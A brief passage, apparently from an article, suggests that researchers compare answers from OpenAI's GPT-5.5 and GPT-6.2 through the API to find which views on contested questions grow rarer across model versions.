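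Researchers could study some of this by putting the same contested questions to successive models. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026 but kept it available through its API, where it released GPT-6.2 in November, according to Releasebot. Anyone with API access could collect many answers from both models and see which views had become rarer. If the same views kept disappearing from one model to the next, researchers would have to find out whether users' writing and ratings had contributed.
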